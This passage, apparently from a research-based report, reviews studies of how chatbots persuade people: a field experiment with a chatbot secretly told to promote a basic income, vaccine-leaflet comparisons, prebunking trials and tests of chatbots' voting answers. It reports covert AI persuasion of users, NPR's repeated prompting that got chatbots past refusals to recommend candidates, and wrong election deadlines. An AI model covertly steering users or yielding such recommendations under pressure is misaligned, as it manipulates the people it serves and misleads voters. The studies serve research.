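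The main obstacle was that a basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily summary and suggested topics on the home page, but 40% still never saw it mentioned. The chatbot raised the subject in 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had chosen it because it touches on jobs, money and AI.

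The mentions that did occur were also weak. Among people who received at least one argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. A typical covert conversation had 54 words about a basic income, compared with 212 in a typical open one.

In an earlier part of the study, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had a similar hidden instruction to favour it. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later, so covertness in itself was apparently not the problem.

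Users in the covert group were somewhat more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that tried harder to persuade users would presumably lose more of them, and outsiders could catch it by regularly comparing the chatbot's answers.

### Does reach matter more than skill?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, and the teams that ran those experiments partly agree. Hackenburg's team describes attention as a critical bottleneck, because it is unclear how many people would have a long political discussion with a chatbot without being paid. Messages also vary far more in how much exposure they get than in how persuasive they are.

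The advertisements for COVID-19 vaccination each had a tiny effect, but they reached 2.1 billion people and changed an estimated 11.6 million survey answers. A chatbot that shifted 21 people in every hundred would need about 55 million open, sustained conversations to match that. The comparison is loose because the questions were different, but few propagandists could arrange so many conversations.

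The field experiment is a limited guide to how well chatbots persuade people of falsehoods, because it tested an opinion about policy on a subject that was not very partisan. The researchers also gave the chatbot only mild instructions. They expect even smaller effects on more divisive subjects. A company might get a larger effect by training its model to persuade instead of only instructing it to. An effect of 0.034 standard deviations could also matter in a close election if millions of people were exposed to the chatbot.

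The largest gap is that the chatbot had to wait for an opening to raise its claim, while someone who asks a chatbot whether a rumour is true has already raised the subject. The X users who asked Grok about Netanyahu's hand, for example, had seen the rumour and wanted an answer. A false answer to that kind of question may work more like the open conversation than the covert one.

Such questions may be a small part of what people do with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%. But the total number of conversations is very large, and during an epidemic or a war the share about the emergency would probably be much higher.

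## Government materials compared with chatbots

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, compared a government leaflet with a chatbot among 1,297 parents and found that the leaflet was at least as persuasive. By contrast, a conversation with GPT-4o moved British opinions about 50% more than a short written message did.

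### One leaflet and two chatbots

The vaccine protects against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and other cancers. The researchers recruited parents online in March and April 2025, almost two thirds of them in the United States, a third in the United Kingdom and 3% in Canada. Each had a child aged 11 to 17 who, as far as the parent knew, had not had the vaccine. The parents rated their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at an average of 27 on a scale from 0 to 100.

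About a week later, the researchers randomly divided the parents into four groups. One got no message. Another read about 600 words on HPV from their own country's health authority and could not move on for three minutes. The other two groups spent at least three minutes talking to GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to encourage vaccination and given each parent's main reason for hesitating. The "default" chatbot wrote in the model's usual style, with paragraphs and bullet points. The "conversational" one could use no more than three sentences per message.

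The table shows how much more likely parents said they were to vaccinate, compared with those who got no message. "Not clear" again means the difference could easily be due to chance.

| What parents saw | Straight after | 15 days later | 45 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government leaflet | +13.5 points | +6.1 | +5.9 |
| Default chatbot | +12.1 | +3.3 (not clear) | +3.7 (not clear) |
| Conversational chatbot | +8.4 | +3.8 | +3.0 (not clear) |

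The immediate effects (Cohen's d) were 0.53 for the leaflet, 0.48 for the default chatbot and 0.33 for the conversational chatbot. The leaflet and the default chatbot did about equally well, but the conversational chatbot did significantly worse than the leaflet. It also wrote less than the default chatbot (373 words per conversation against 821), which fits the British finding that chatbots persuade more when they give more facts.

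After 45 days, only the leaflet still had a statistically significant effect (d = 0.17). It retained 44% of its initial effect in points, whereas the effect of the COVID-19 corrections had disappeared after a similar time. But the leaflet was only two or three points ahead of the chatbots by then, neither gap was significant, and the default chatbot's effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). It is therefore safer to conclude only that the chatbots had no advantage, which still matters to a ministry that already has a leaflet.

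None of the messages detectably raised the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated. This result is much less certain than the results on intentions, because only 82 parents reported a vaccination by day 45. The odds of vaccination in the leaflet group were an estimated 1.57 times those in the control group, with a plausible range from 0.82 to 3.03, so a substantial benefit is still possible. Forty-five days is also a short time to decide, book an appointment and attend it.

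### Dropout, attention and an uncontroversial vaccine

About 19% of parents in the chatbot groups never answered the main question, compared with 13% in the leaflet group and 10% in the control group. Most of the difference came from people who opened the survey but left before finishing the conversation. Across all groups, the people who dropped out were slightly more hesitant about vaccines than those who stayed, so the chatbots' results may look a little better than they should. Sehgal and colleagues filled in the missing answers with statistical estimates based on similar parents, which can't account for differences that nobody measured.

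The three minutes were a minimum, and parents spent about 70 seconds longer with the default chatbot than with the leaflet. The minimum probably helped the leaflet more, because few parents would spend three minutes on a page of health advice unless they were paid, while a person who opens a chatbot usually has a question. In another American trial that Sehgal and colleagues describe, a GPT-4 chatbot beat a CDC brochure, but parents spent far more time with the chatbot and answered the questions in the same sitting. A leaflet can apparently match a chatbot if people read it, but getting them to read it is difficult.

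HPV vaccination also divides people less by party than COVID-19 vaccination does, and the American parents read the CDC's material before the agency rewrote its page on autism. Many of the parents' reasons for hesitating were not false beliefs. They rated side effects most important, at 70 out of 100, followed closely by wanting to decide as a family (68) and the child not being sexually active (65). The trial therefore measured general persuasion more than success in correcting false beliefs.

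Most importantly, the leaflet and the chatbots argued for the same true position. A clinician checked 50 of the chatbots' more factual replies and found them all accurate. A chatbot told to mislead can be about as persuasive as one arguing for the truth, and the trial doesn't show whether parents who had read the leaflet would have resisted a misleading chatbot.

### The same facts as an article or a conversation

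A good leaflet may reduce false beliefs almost as much as a chatbot conversation that presents the same facts, because the facts seem to produce most of the effect. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier experiments. In the first, talking to a chatbot lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 22%. In the follow-up, the effect disappeared when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without offering counter-evidence.

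Shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, had 5,432 registered voters either read an AI-written article or talk to a chatbot that covered the same material. Some got an advance warning about rumours of voting by non-citizens or of errors in the voter rolls. The control group got neutral material on other election topics, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two real published articles that spread such rumours, including one about thousands of dead people on New Mexico's rolls.

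The warnings lowered confidence in the rumours immediately and when the team questioned 4,385 of the voters again a week after the election. The article did about as well as the chatbot. Trust in the election also rose, and the estimated gain was somewhat larger for the chatbot, but the increase in trust shrank after the result. Linegar and colleagues point out that voters whose candidate has won trust the election more anyway, which could hide the effect of a message. Only one voter in ten got the article, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the two formats.

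The messages in that experiment did not come from an election office. *Can AI-Based Corrections Restore Trust in Electoral Integrity?*, an Australian study by Osbern Huang, came closer to testing a chatbot that speaks for the state. Participants first wrote down their views on matters such as electoral fraud and ballot security, and an AI system summarised those views. Some then read a factsheet and others talked to an AI system, in each case with or without the Australian Electoral Commission's name. Of two further groups, one got unrelated content and the other got nothing.

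People who had the conversation agreed less with false claims about elections than those two groups did, and trusted the electoral process more, especially if they found the AI fair and responsive. The Commission's name changed the effect, since it could make the message more credible but also made some people suspicious. Similarly, the European Commission's signature made a correction less effective among people with little trust in the EU.

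Huang's abstract reports the direction of these effects but does not report their size or whether the conversation worked better than the factsheet. Participants also judged the AI's fairness themselves, and those it had persuaded may have been more inclined to call it fair. Still, the result suggests that an agency should test its chatbot with and without the agency's name before launching it.

### Chatbots inside a health service

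Trials in China have had better results with actual behaviour, and they come closest to showing what a government's own chatbot could do. Sehgal and colleagues describe one involving schools, in which parents could consult a chatbot built on a large language model whenever they liked for two weeks. These parents were substantially more likely to book or obtain the HPV vaccine for their child than parents who were offered nothing. Two other trials raised uptake of pneumococcal vaccination and HIV self-testing. Their chatbots were wholly or partly scripted and were one step in a health service's normal procedure.

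These trials did not compare the chatbot with a leaflet under equal conditions, so they can't show that the conversation itself made the difference. Parents in the school trial had two weeks of access and could return with new questions, while those in Sehgal's trial had one short session. Help with arranging a vaccination or a test probably also mattered, as reminders did in the Californian text-message trial.

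Another advantage of a scripted chatbot for an agency is that it gives only answers somebody wrote and approved in advance. It will sometimes fail to answer, but it won't invent a side effect or a deadline.

### Does a chatbot teach people to spot falsehoods?

An agency can't answer every false claim, so it would help if people who used a chatbot became better at judging claims without it. Rani and colleagues tested this over four weeks with 67 people. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone.

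The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items people discussed with it. On new items, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more fakes. Their accuracy before they talked to the chatbot in each session fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance.

The study provides fairly good evidence that the conversations taught no lasting skill. Its evidence that they made people worse is weaker, because no group did the same exercise without a chatbot and people may have become tired or bored with the task. The sample was also small, after 28 of the original 105 participants dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks.

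Participants who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. Changing it was sensible here because the researchers had removed the items that the chatbot misjudged in earlier tests. Outside an experiment, nobody removes such items, and people used to relying on a chatbot would have little reason to check a wrong answer like Grok's about the Netanyahu videos.

### ChatGPT's verdict against a news label

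People may give a chatbot's verdict about as much weight as an institution's. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025), 1,000 participants rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, and another saw labels from Ground News, a service that classifies news coverage by political leaning. A third group saw those labels reversed, and a control group saw no assessments or labels.

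The title is stronger than the averages support, because the Ground News labels raised perceived accuracy slightly more than ChatGPT did. ChatGPT's effects were more consistent, though. Its assessments had similar effects on liberals, moderates and conservatives, while Ground News had less effect on conservatives and on people whose politics didn't match the headline. ChatGPT also raised ratings of headlines it called accurate and lowered ratings of those it called inaccurate.

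The comparison is somewhat unfair because ChatGPT indicated whether a headline was accurate, while Ground News showed only which political side was covering the story. Neither is a government source, and a public agency might do better or worse than Ground News.

The CDC can no longer count on its verdicts to persuade people in both parties. If a chatbot's verdicts can, an agency has a strong interest in what the chatbot says, because a wrong verdict could persuade them just as well.

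### Wrong answers about voting

Voting rules are a good test of how well chatbots pass on official information, because an election office has usually already published the right answer. The day before the US midterm elections, NPR, the American public radio network, reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The figures came from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, whose founder, Page Gardner, had published them a week earlier in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026).

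The nonprofit's contractor entered common Google searches, word for word, into ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's report.

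Other tests produced very different figures. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a 2024 test in which a Meta model produced a false claim that people in California had a right to vote by text message. A nonprofit tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries twice in 2025 and 2026 for States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports another test by Forum AI.

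| Source | When | What it tested | Election answers with factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof News | 2024 | Five AI models | About half |
| States United | September–October 2025 | ChatGPT and Google AI | 8.2% and 6.9% |
| States United | January–February 2026 | ChatGPT and Google AI | None found |
| Bloomberg Government | Published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok | Nearly 36% |
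| Gardner | October 2026 | Seven AI products | 13.9%, on voting logistics only |

The table does not show a trend, because the tests covered different products and used different questions. The Forum AI questions went well beyond voting rules. Early in 2026, States United asked a fixed list of questions, mostly about three states. The October test covered 63 close races as their deadlines were approaching, when an outdated answer does the most harm. No single error rate applies to all chatbots, and a voter can't tell from an answer which kind of chatbot they are using.

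### What the companies replied

Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because part of the test used its interface for software developers instead of the public website. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the two internally and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot responds to election questions. Bot Mutiny reports no different error rate from either company.

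NPR had also run its own test, asking five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five refused at first, but four listed candidates for a liberal or a conservative voter after two or three prompts, in some cases after being told that the user was in a hurry. OpenAI objected that the experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that Claude's lists answered the criteria in the prompts, and that it had since updated Claude's instructions. Meta pointed to its general spending on safety, and SpaceX, which offers Grok, did not reply.

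OpenAI's objection partly holds for NPR's own test, since few voters would keep pressing a chatbot in that way. It doesn't apply to the test of voting rules, which used questions that people commonly type into Google.

Anthropic also announced in mid-October that Claude would draw on a database of voting information kept by Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit, as The News International reported in *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). Some of the October answers may predate that change. Giving a chatbot checked data is probably more reliable than leaving it to find the right page, but no published test seems to have compared Claude's answers before and after the change.

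### How official pages reach people through a chatbot

About half of American adults now use chatbots, and 60% say they read the AI summaries above their search results, according to surveys that States United cites. Some people ask chatbots about government business other than voting. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, a category that includes people trying to use government services.

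State and local government pages made up 41.5% of the links in the AI answers States United tested in 2026, compared with 12.3% for Wikipedia. But ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in only 39.4% of its answers. Google's summaries did so in 55.6% before Google replaced many of them with lists of links during the test. The exception was the question of where to vote, for which ChatGPT named the official site in 88.2% of its answers, presumably because it could not look up a voter's polling place itself.

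A chatbot that gives the right deadline without naming the election office answers the voter's immediate question but doesn't tell them where to check the next claim. States United also found that ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, so even answers without factual errors could mislead.

Election offices can fix part of this by publishing their deadlines in both English and Spanish, which gives chatbots something better to cite. In the nonprofit's October test, chatbots refused, returned an error or gave no answer to 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the official pages they cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish. The offices' pages will compete with those that campaigns and influence operations already write in the hope that chatbots will repeat them.
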